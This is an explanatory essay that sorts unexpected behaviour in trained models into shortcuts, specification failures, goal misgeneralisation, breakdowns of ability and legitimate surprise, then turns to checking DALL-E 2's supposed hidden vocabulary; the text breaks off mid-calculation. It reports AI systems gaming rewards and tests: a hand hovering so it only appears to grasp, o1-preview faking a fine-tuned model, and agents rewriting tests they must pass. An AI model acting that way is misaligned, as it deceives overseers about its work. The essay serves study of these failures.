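# Whether unexpected learned behaviours in models reflect spurious patterns or specification failures

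## From what designers want to what a model does

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples and feedback rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Engineers choose the program's general form, which includes many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs score well. Because nobody writes out the finished behaviour, trained models fairly often do things that nobody planned. For example, a chatbot may start bringing up goblins, or two models that have to cooperate may develop a private shorthand that people cannot readily read.

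When a model behaves unexpectedly, it may have learned a spurious pattern in its data, its scoring may have favoured the wrong thing (a specification failure), or it may have found a good solution that people had not foreseen. To tell which, researchers have to trace the steps from what the designers wanted to what the model did.

Rudner and Toner (2021) describe three kinds of specification in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. The ideal specification is what the designers want, such as a robot that carries a mug across a room without breaking anything. The design specification is the stand-in they build into the system, perhaps a formula that penalises slowness and coming too close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot does. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call these three wishes, blueprint and behaviour. Adding two stages between blueprint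 and behaviour, the training data and the function the model learns from them, helps with diagnosis because many unexpected behaviours start there.

### One task, link by link

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses CoinRun, a simple platform video game. Designers want an agent (a model that chooses actions) to collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles.

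The next step is the scoring rule, which gave the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. A reward is a number that scores an action or its result, and training with rewards is called reinforcement learning. Other models learn from labels, which are correct answers someone has attached to the examples, or from people's ratings of their outputs. "Training signal" covers rewards, labels and ratings.

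CoinRun's reward signal was sound, since only the coin gave a reward. In other tasks, the reward itself fails to capture what the designers want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block upside down. Human feedback doesn't reliably prevent this. In one grasping task that used it, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar experiment, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing their evaluators but no better at being correct.

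The next link is the training data. CoinRun generates its levels by algorithm, so the agent trained on many different layouts, but in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin always meant reaching the end, so the reward could not distinguish between the two. Training data can surprise people when a feature never varies, or varies in step with something else, and often it is a feature no one thought to check.

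Response length is a recent example. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies an effect in which fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on one narrow task makes the model misbehave across a broad range of questions. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to undo the damage almost at once, but much of that quick recovery came from a difference in response lengths in the data. When the experimenters evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

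The fourth link is the learned function. If several settings of the parameters would score equally well, which one training produces depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a given kind of model and training method to reach some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect models to learn stand-in goals when these are easier to learn than the intended one, and "move right" does seem easier than "find the coin". They also ran a cleaner test in a maze. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, a reward that did not favour colour over shape, and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way to it.

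The last stage is the model's behaviour in use. Generalisation means doing well on cases that were not in the training data, and it gets harder under distribution shift, when the new cases differ in kind from the old ones. Langosco and colleagues created such a shift by putting the coin at random reachable spots. The agent still ran and jumped capably, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

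The agent may not have ignored the coin as fully as the story usually suggests. In *CoinRun* (2023), a rerun of the experiment, the trained agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. Most of those coins were simply in the way. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found nearly the same rewards, which fits that explanation. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy blind to it would have, so the coin may still have influenced it slightly.

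Language models complicate this link because they can also learn in context, changing their behaviour in response to text they have just read, with no change to their weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every sample had exactly two unknowns, and in each the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher could handle expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", although its instructions told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. The ten samples served as training data and included no expressions without unknowns, so, like the CoinRun levels, they didn't separate the intended behaviour from the one the model learned.

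### Two functions that fit the same data

Shah and colleagues formalise the structure these cases share. An intended function f* maps inputs to outputs, such as pictures to labels or game states to actions. Training searches a family of functions f_θ, where θ is a setting of the parameters, and selects using a scoring function s(f_θ, D_train), which measures how well f_θ does on the training data D_train. A problem can arise when two settings θ₁ and θ₂ both score well on D_train but give different outputs on D_test, the data the model meets later. Since the score does not favour either setting, which one training finds depends on inductive bias and on accidents such as the parameters' random initial values.

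A toy version of CoinRun, with invented levels, makes the point. The numbers are the rewards that each rule would earn.

| Level | Where the coin sits | Rule A: go to the coin | Rule B: go to the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1: flat ground | right-hand end | 10 | 10 |
| Training 2: a pit to jump | right-hand end | 10 | 10 |
| Training 3: two monsters | right-hand end | 10 | 10 |
| New: flat ground | high ledge, halfway along | 10 | 0 |

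A thousand more rows like the first three would not distinguish the two rules. Neither would the held-out test, the standard check on a trained model. Engineers set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and then score it on the part it has not seen. Both rules would pass perfectly. A held-out test can support predictions about future cases from the same source, but it provides very little evidence about cases from anywhere else.

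The two functions may differ internally. Shah and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant that learns what a customer, Alice, wants by fitting weights to her past choices. Each flight's value is a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three and dislikes stops most. In one past choice she took a non-stop night flight at a cost of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her weights give these flights values of −10, −12 and −13. The weights 1, −5 and 2 describe someone who likes paying more and flying at night, but they give values of 9, 1 and 3, so they pick the same flight. They also match her other recorded choice. Both times only one non-stop flight was on offer, and the shared dislike of stops decided the choice. Given a cheap day flight and an expensive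 night flight, both non-stop, the second set of weights would pick the expensive night flight.

Engineers call a training set-up underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. To look for this in working systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines the random steps in training. The models matched on held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification by how many ways there are to fit the training data and still give different predictions on shifted data.

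Sometimes the intended function fits the training data worse than an unintended one, rather than tying with it. D'Amour and colleagues call this structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous, sometimes perhaps on evidence that the photograph did not contain, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on the training data than one that used it. One would expect every model trained the same way to show this fault, whereas with a tie, retraining under a new seed can give a different model.

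### Two senses of "specification"

Whether CoinRun counts as a specification failure depends on how broadly "specification" is defined. In the narrow sense, the specification is the rule, or the people, that score the model's outputs. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) uses this sense. It presents a set of small test environments, each with a performance function hidden from the agent, and classes a problem as one of specification if the agent's reward differs from that function, or as one of robustness if the two match but the agent still does badly. CoinRun is a robustness problem under this classification.

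In the broad sense, the specification is everything designers use to convey the task. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards, and by that definition a coin that never moves is a defect in the specification. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also includes the training data, and distinguishes incorrect specifications from underspecified ones. The terms vary between papers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that under-specification often causes *misspecified* goals, whereas Shah and colleagues reserve "underspecification" for cases in which the feedback was correct but consistent with several goals.

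Designers did choose those levels and could have chosen others, which gives the broad sense some support. But the broad sense makes almost any surprise a specification failure, so the label no longer helps diagnose what to repair. "Specification" therefore has the narrow sense here unless a qualifier widens it.

### Why the diagnosis matters

The Lego arm needed a new reward, because flipping the red block earned the existing one every time. More training, or more varied training, would probably have made the arm better at flipping blocks. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues write that a fuller reward would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

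CoinRun's reward was already correct, so the fix was to change the training levels. Any new reward that the agent still received at the end of every training level would have fit both rules, "reach the coin" and "go to the end of the level". Langosco and colleagues found that behaviour improved greatly when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level. Surprisingly few cases are enough to separate two rules, provided that someone has identified which rules the training data fails to distinguish. Shah and colleagues recommend that engineers get the scoring function right before they vary the data. That order makes sense because varied data with a bad scoring function would teach the wrong behaviour more thoroughly.

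Some unexpected behaviours don't need fixing. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move startled human experts and proved pivotal in the game. The researchers place it on a spectrum with the flipped block and concede that they have no objective way to tell behaviours that need fixing from those that don't.

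Other surprises need fixes at more than one link, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced much of the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. A reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. This was a fault in the scoring, but the word also became more common in answers without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward had never applied. Engineers had been feeding model-written answers back in as training examples, which gave the habit a second way to spread. OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause and still had the habit, so for its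 coding tool Codex the company resorted to a written instruction to limit mentions of goblins.

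## The possible verdicts on a surprising behaviour

Researchers mostly choose among five verdicts when a model behaves unexpectedly: learned shortcut, specification failure, goal misgeneralisation, breakdown of ability and legitimate surprise. The terms come from different papers with different purposes, so they overlap, and two can apply to the same behaviour. For example, ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins started with a badly chosen reward and then spread through training examples that already contained them.

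### Learned shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change, because it relies on an unintended cue (a feature of the input that the model's output depends on). For example, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network (a model made of layers of simple connected units) to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than random guessing once position no longer indicated the shape.

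Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules that a network could learn into nested sets. The largest contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer 'star' if there is a white pixel", which fails because pictures of both kinds contain white pixels. The next set contains the rules that get the training pictures right. Some of those fail on new pictures from the same source, for instance because the network has in effect memorised its examples. This is overfitting, which an ordinary held-out test detects. A smaller set contains the rules that pass that test too. The toy task has at least three of these, which classify pictures by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The smallest set contains the intended solution, which still works when someone moves or resizes the shapes. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the held-out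 test but lie outside this smallest set.

Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right cue. People usually sort such pictures by shape, but Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". If a designer wanted to sort pictures by layout, position would be the intended cue, and a network that used shape would be taking the shortcut.

### Specification failure

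In a specification failure, the training signal itself favours the unwanted behaviour. A standard example, described by Krakovna and colleagues, is a robot arm that flipped a red Lego block because flipping it earned the reward more easily than stacking it.

Every label on the star and moon pictures was correct, but the Lego reward was high for the wrong result. The two models would also respond differently to changed conditions. Moving the stars exposes the position rule, but a capable arm could keep flipping the blocks and collecting the reward if they were moved around the table.

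*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 such stories, retells another famous case, from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The agent's reward was the in-game score, and the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, it scored 20% more than human players on average. A test that used the same score would have rated the agent better than people at racing, even though it was not really racing.

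A learned shortcut is the better verdict on the skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, though the case looks borderline because using the ink raised its training score. That score compared the classifier's answers with diagnoses. If the diagnoses were right, then for any single photograph, a correct answer based on the lesion alone scored as well as one based on the ink. The problem was which photographs had ink on them.

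### Goal misgeneralisation and breakdown of ability

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though its training signal was correct. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that moves through a simulated landscape full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order drawn at random for each run. The agent receives a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order sometimes accompanied the agent, which learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared.

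The experimenters then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always heads for a wrong sphere. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than if it had chosen actions at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so in principle it could have detected the problem and started exploring on its own.

The agent was never rewarded in training for following the bot. An auxiliary score did train it to predict the bot's position relative to its own. That may have made the bot an unusually easy cue to pick up, but it didn't reward the agent for going the same way.

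When the experimenters instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Shah and colleagues call this capability misgeneralisation; a plainer name is "breakdown of ability". It is usually the less harmful failure. In this task, an agent that does nothing or moves at random typically ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while an agent that capably follows an anti-expert accumulates a large negative reward.

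To separate the two failures, Shah and colleagues need to define what a model can do and what it is in effect trying to do. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a short round of fine-tuning, gets it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with* a goal if it already does that task well without any tuning. In goal misgeneralisation, the model's behaviour in training is consistent with both the intended goal and another one. Three things then hold in the new setting:

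1. The model is capable of what the intended goal requires.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with the other goal.

The agent with the anti-expert meets all three conditions, since it can still navigate, fails to visit the spheres in order, and succeeds at following its partner. The agent with the flipped view fails the third condition. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

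The conditions leave some room for judgement. Any behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing exactly that, so Shah and colleagues ask for a "non-trivial" task on which the model scores nearly as well as possible, but they don't say what counts as trivial. They also call their definition of capability provisional. Applying the conditions also requires knowing that the feedback was correct. They list the language model InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting only as a possible example, because its raters may have preferred such answers.

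Shah and colleagues say that spurious correlations in image classification can be viewed as goal misgeneralisation. A classifier that labels a skin lesion malignant when the photograph contains a ruler has the unintended goal "detect rulers", and one that tells wolves from huskies by the snow has the unintended goal "detect snow". On this view, goal misgeneralisation is shortcut learning in which the model does some other recognisable task well.

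Shah and colleagues' own first condition makes it hard to count some classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralisation. One system seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the picture, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was at the hospital. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it did this without learning much about pneumonia. If so, a little tuning might not turn it into a pneumonia detector, in which case it would show shortcut learning without goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by listing the relevant capability as "image feature detection", which is generous. The concept fits agents better, because an observer can see that the agent still runs, jumps or finds its way.

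The line between shortcuts and breakdowns of ability is also blurred. The agent with the flipped view also did well in training and badly afterwards, so judged by the nested sets alone, its rule would count as a shortcut. It doesn't count as one because a shortcut must rely on an "unintended cue", and the agent's designers presumably didn't mind it relying on the sky being at the top.

### Legitimate surprise

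A legitimate surprise is a behaviour that the designers did not foresee but endorse once they understand it. The usual example is AlphaGo's Move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge of the board, though Go players learn to play it only on the third or fourth. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who was with DeepMind's team in Seoul, as saying that players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, colleagues following the match spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan could be. Human players have since adopted some of the ideas that such programs introduced.

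A surprising move in Go is easy to judge because winning was both what the designers wanted and what the reward measured. A legal move that helped to win was unlikely to sacrifice anything else they cared about.

All five kinds of behaviour can pass an ordinary held-out test. They differ in what the training signal favoured and in what happens when conditions change.

| Verdict | Training signal | When conditions change | Example |
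|---|---|---|---|
| Learned shortcut | Rewards right answers, which an unintended cue also happens to give | Answers go wrong once the cue and the right answer separate | Stars and moons sorted by position |
| Specification failure | Scores the unwanted behaviour above the intended one | The behaviour can continue wherever the same signal rewards it | Lego block flipped over |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Correct, but fits more than one goal | The model competently pursues the wrong goal | Agent following the anti-expert |
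| Breakdown of ability | Correct | The model stops doing anything coherent | The same agent with its view flipped |
| Legitimate surprise | Scores the behaviour highly, and the designers agree on reflection | The behaviour still serves the designers' purpose | Move 37 |

### Is every shortcut a specification failure?

The table treats shortcuts and specification failures as different things, which they are in the narrow sense of "specification". In the broad sense, a short argument makes every shortcut a specification failure:

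1. The specification is everything that designers use to convey the task, including the training data.
2. A specification is faulty if an unwanted solution satisfies it at least as well as the intended one does.
3. A learned shortcut satisfies the training data at least as well as the intended solution does.
4. So whenever a model learns a shortcut, its specification was faulty.

In the star and moon task, the designers wanted the network to sort by shape, but sorting by position worked equally well on the pictures they gave it. A natural conclusion is that they conveyed the task badly.

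A forum post, *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, reaches a similar conclusion using terms from alignment research. Roughly, an outer alignment failure is a mismatch between what designers want and the objective they set, and an inner alignment failure is a mismatch between that objective and what the model pursues. The post claims that if training optimised successfully, any failure to generalise from training to deployment is an outer failure. Its example treats natural selection as the designer and reproduction as the aim. Birth control counts as an outer failure and masturbation as an inner one, presumably because humans evolved without modern contraception but could always masturbate.

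The second premise is the most open to challenge, since the first is a choice about words and the third is nearly true by definition. The rule "go to the coin, except when the sky is purple" fits any set of CoinRun levels that has no purple skies. Every finite dataset is consistent with some unwanted rule like this, so the second premise implies that every specification that relies on examples is faulty, including those behind models that work well. Shah and colleagues make a related point about features that never change during training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major world war, and nobody could vary all such features.

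A defender could weaken the premise so that a specification is faulty only if its designers should have seen the gap. That would cover the stars and moons, and probably the image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them. It would less easily cover the high-frequency patterns, almost invisible to people, that Geirhos and colleagues count among shortcut features. So the weaker premise shows only that some shortcuts are specification failures.

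Whether a model learns a shortcut also depends on the choice of network. The star and moon network was fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have taken the position shortcut, even with the same pictures and labels. If a different network removes the problem, it is odd to blame the data alone. One could widen "specification" again to include the network's design, but then a specification failure would be anything that went wrong in a system people built. More defensibly, the data made the shortcut possible and the network's inductive bias made it likely. A fault in the broad specification is therefore one ingredient of a shortcut, and the two diagnoses don't compete.

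In the narrow sense, either verdict can apply without the other. The star network learned a shortcut from correct labels. The Lego arm had a faulty reward, and its solution did not depend on an accident of the training scenes. Another post, *Outer vs inner misalignment*, defends a similar division by asking what caused the misbehaviour. A model that is no longer training cannot learn from the rewards it would receive in the new environment, so the causes have to lie in the rewards it received during training and in how its policy generalises from them. The post sorts failures by whether wrong rewards or inductive biases were the primary cause, which allows for mixed cases.

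The best reason to keep the narrow distinction is that the two kinds of failure need different fixes. The Lego arm needed a new reward, whereas the CoinRun agent needed only new training levels.

Dharna and colleagues describe a case that seems to reverse this reasoning. Researchers were training agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, and the rewards were rising. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run outside the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, then took over and won for them. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over. Dharna and colleagues therefore classify the case as a weakness of the environment, but they say it would have counted as a faulty reward if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for the handover.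 A category assigned this way can't help researchers choose a repair, because it depends on which repair they chose.

That is a problem for the distinction between reward and environment, which Dharna and colleagues themselves call fuzzy. They also think the CoastRunners agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had had no lagoon. But the narrow verdict depends on whether training scored the unwanted behaviour above the intended one. In StarCraft it evidently did, whichever repair the researchers preferred, and both repairs would have worked by removing the behaviour's advantage in reward. In the original CoinRun levels, by contrast, going to the end of the level never scored higher than going to the coin.

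Some cases fit both verdicts. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from ever shooting a fireball, and it could put out fireballs that were starting to form. Inside the imitation, this scored better than dodging fireballs, as in a specification failure. It also relied on a quirk that the real game did not share, as a shortcut does. A better imitation would remove both problems.

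Specialists do not apply the labels "outer failure" and "inner failure" consistently. *Pop quiz* reports how more than ten full-time alignment researchers classified two scenarios. A majority called the first an outer failure, and almost everyone called the second an inner failure, although it was the same scenario with more information added. *Pop quiz* concludes that sorting failures into outer and inner is misguided. The quiz was informal and the group small, but the result fits the rest of the argument. People who hear that a model failed tend to fill in missing facts about its training, and their verdict depends on what they assume. A diagnosis is more useful if it reports those facts, such as which behaviour earned what reward in which situation, before attaching a label.

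### Loophole or insight

The fact that training favoured a surprising behaviour does not prove that something went wrong. AlphaGo's training favoured moves like Move 37, its unexpected but strong move against Lee Sedol. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they had no objective way to distinguish such a move from that of an agent that flipped a Lego block to earn reward instead of stacking it.

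The same behaviour can be good or bad depending on why someone trained the agent. Krakovna and colleagues point out that researchers who use a game to test learning algorithms want to know whether the agent can achieve the objective they gave it. For them, a loophole is a good sign because the agent has found a new way to score. It is a problem only for someone who wants the agent to do the intended task, such as stacking blocks.

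The behaviour alone does little to determine the verdict, as one of Dharna and colleagues' stories shows. Simulated walking robots usually train with a rule that ends the run when the torso drops too low. A team searching for as many different gaits as possible removed the rule out of curiosity. The robot fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues call this an exploit, but the team had chosen to remove the safeguard, and the result was a gait they had thought impossible.

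In another case, researchers at DeepMind trained a controller to hold a plasma steady inside a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. It succeeded for two seconds, which the physicists who ran the reactor had not thought possible. It did so partly by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again, so the team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it. The strategy was an insight about plasma, but it was also a specification failure because nobody had written down that the controller should not strain the machine.

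Dharna and colleagues rightly conclude that optimisation does not distinguish "between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole". People can still agree on most cases once they have said what they want a system for. For example, nobody who wants stacked blocks would defend flipping one instead. Cases are harder to judge when people discover what they wanted only after a model violates it. A sensible test is whether the designers would still endorse the behaviour if they knew how it worked and all its drawbacks. Applying this test may take time. The experts watching Move 37 could not tell at first whether it was a blunder, and the tokamak result looked like a success until someone considered the coils.

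### What "reward hacking" means

Recent writing often distinguishes bad scoring from bad generalisation, but the popular term "reward hacking" can apply to both. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which a model can end up acting against people's intentions. In *goal misspecification*, the goal that a developer or user gives the model is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. This definition mentions users, so it also covers a badly worded request to a finished chatbot. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data, as in the example of the agent that went past the coin. The report defines reward hacking as finding unintended shortcuts that score well on "training or evaluation objectives", so the term also covers exploiting a test that played no part in the model's training.

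Other writers classify these failures differently. Dharna and colleagues use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "specification gaming" for the general failure and "reward hacking" only for cases that exploit the reward signal or the means of evaluation, such as the code that runs a program's tests. Geirhos and colleagues had earlier counted reward hacking as a kind of shortcut learning, citing a program that paused Tetris so that it would never lose.

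The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the term covers two phenomena that need separate names. One of these, *misspecified-reward exploitation*, happens during training, when a model earns a high reward from the reward function R by using a strategy that the developers would have preferred R not to reward. If it is possible to define a true reward R′ that captures what they wanted, the model scores well on R and badly on R′. The diagnosis therefore depends on R and R′ as well as on the model's behaviour.

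*Task gaming* is cheating on a task described to the model in words. In an example from the evaluation organisation METR, researchers asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it did. After a few failed attempts, the model rewrote the script to copy an existing model and add random noise to the weights, which made the copy look fine-tuned. An observer can call this task gaming without knowing how o1-preview was trained.

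The two often coincide, because a model that earns reward for cheating in training may well keep cheating. But they can also occur separately. A reward that overvalues the word "genuinely" will produce a model that overuses it, which isn't cheating on a task. Models can also learn to cheat without a misspecified reward. The post cites experiments in which models learned to game tasks from training with perfectly accurate labels, or from reading documents about reward hacking. It also mentions a speculation that well-specified training taught the leading models to be persistent, which led them to cheat when they couldn't reach an honest solution. That might well be goal misgeneralisation by Shah and colleagues' definition, and closing loopholes in the training tasks would not be enough to fix it.

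The post considers an objection similar to the broad argument about shortcuts. One could assign an implicit reward function to any training, even on plain text, and then every unwanted behaviour would exploit a misspecified reward. The post rejects this as unnatural and too broad to be useful. It does accept that the two phenomena would be nearly the same in a model that pursued reward for its own sake, since such a model would treat getting a high score as its task. The writer knew of no such model.

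Current papers still use the single term for both. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds for language models and report that specification gaming appears "zero-shot", before any training on the rewards in question. Under the post's division, this result is closer to task gaming, and it cannot by itself show that anyone ever rewarded the models for such behaviour.

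The post recommends reserving "reward hacking" for misspecified-reward exploitation. People may already use the term too broadly for that to succeed, but the distinction is worth making under any name. Someone who catches a coding agent rewriting the tests it was supposed to pass can immediately call it task gaming, but they would have to find out what the training rewarded before calling it a specification failure in training.

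## Checking that the behaviour is real

All five verdicts depend on there being a stable behaviour to explain, and sometimes there isn't one. A few striking outputs can look like a pattern when someone has picked them out of many, or when nobody has checked what the model does with similar inputs. So the first check is whether the model does the surprising thing repeatedly, and more often than expected by chance or from a fair comparison.

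In 2022, two researchers reported that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, seemed to have a hidden vocabulary. Their claim is a good case for practising how to check that a behaviour is real, because they described their method clearly and several quite different explanations fit their examples.

### Reading words off pictures

DALL-E 2 turned written prompts into pictures, but it was bad at spelling. When a prompt called for writing in the picture, the result was often gibberish. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, argued that this gibberish was less random than it looked. They could only send prompts and look at the results, so their method needed nothing else:

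1. Ask for a picture with writing in it, for example "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles."
2. Read the letters off the picture.
3. Send those letters back as a new prompt.
4. See whether the new pictures have a common subject.

The farmers' picture contained "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which produced images of vegetables and birds, respectively, when used as prompts. The researchers suggested that the farmers might be discussing birds that interfered with their vegetables. Another run of the farmer prompt gave "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which seemed to mean bugs or pests. When the researchers joined the bird and bug strings with the word "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. The bird string also produced birds in different styles, such as cartoons, though it sometimes produced flying insects instead.

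Daras and Dimakis reported that only about half of the pictures from the bug string showed bugs or pests, and that most of the others showed different animals. They also reported that some of the gibberish produced random pictures when they fed it back to the model, and that finding robust strings took a lot of experimentation. But they did not report how many strings they had tried.

The method also left Daras and Dimakis a lot of freedom. They had to decide what the letters in a picture spelled, and they transcribed the whales' words in one picture as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea" in the paper but "Wa ch zod rea" on the project page. They also decided what counted as a match after seeing the results. If they had written down "vegetables" beforehand, pictures of birds would have counted as a miss.

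Critics objected quickly. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* quotes the researcher Benjamin Hilton, whose best guess was "random chance". He found that adding "3D render" to the bug prompt produced undersea creatures and rocks. The project page refers to a "DALLE-2 language", but the paper's title mentions only a vocabulary. The paper's acknowledgements thank several people on Twitter for constructive feedback. "Vocabulary" is the safer word, but it still covers two claims that need separate evidence: that certain gibberish strings reliably produce certain kinds of picture, and that DALL-E 2 put those strings into its pictures *because* of what they stood for.

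In a Twitter thread, Joscha Bach (2022) accepted that the bird string worked but called its connection with the writing in the pictures spurious. Bach argued that the generator was piecing together letter shapes and produced different "secret words" every time.

### Rival explanations

The bird string, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", may work because it resembles real words. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, notes that Apodidae and Ploceidae are the Latin names of two bird families. Millière also found that invented names in the style of Latin species names reliably produced pictures of organisms. The string looks rather like a two-part Latin species name, so it would not be surprising if it produced pictures of some kind of animal.

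A related explanation involves tokens, the chunks into which a model splits text before processing it. A common word is usually a single token, while an unfamiliar string splits into several. According to Millière, the bird string shares its initial tokens with the two family names, which could have narrowed "some organism" to "bird". The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* reports that deleting single characters from gibberish words changed the pictures in specific ways. Tokens might explain that too, since removing one letter can change how the rest of a string splits.

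It's also possible that almost any string would produce consistent images. DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, a model that represents texts and pictures as points in one space, with related ones close together. CLIP assigns every string a point in that space, and DALL-E 2 had no way to flag a string as meaningless. Bach's explanation was that random strings can map to consistent regions of the space. Daras and Dimakis conjectured that CLIP placed their bird string close to "bird", which is compatible with Bach's explanation but doesn't explain why CLIP placed it there.

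Finally, if people try many strings and show only the best, a few impressive ones will turn up even if none of them means anything.

These explanations can be true together, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to real words | New strings with the same resemblance give similar pictures | Invent more bird-like names, and alter the bird-like part of the old one |
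| Shared tokens | The effect depends on particular chunks | Compare spellings that look alike but split differently |
| Every string lands somewhere | Many random strings also give consistent pictures | Run control strings that nobody read off a picture |
| Selection | The best strings do much worse the next time | Make new pictures, with the expected subject fixed beforehand |
| Hidden vocabulary | Writing from a picture about whales brings back whale-related subjects more often than writing from other pictures does | Ask judges who don't know the sources to match new pictures to the original prompts |

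Only the last check directly tests whether DALL-E 2 used the strings meaningfully. Showing that one string produces birds every time would not show that the model did.

### How chance produces a vocabulary

Suppose that gibberish means nothing to an image generator, and that each picture made from it falls at random into one of ten equally likely categories, such as birds, bugs or buildings. An experimenter makes four pictures per string and calls the string a word if at least three of them fall into the same category. For a category named in advance, the probability of this is

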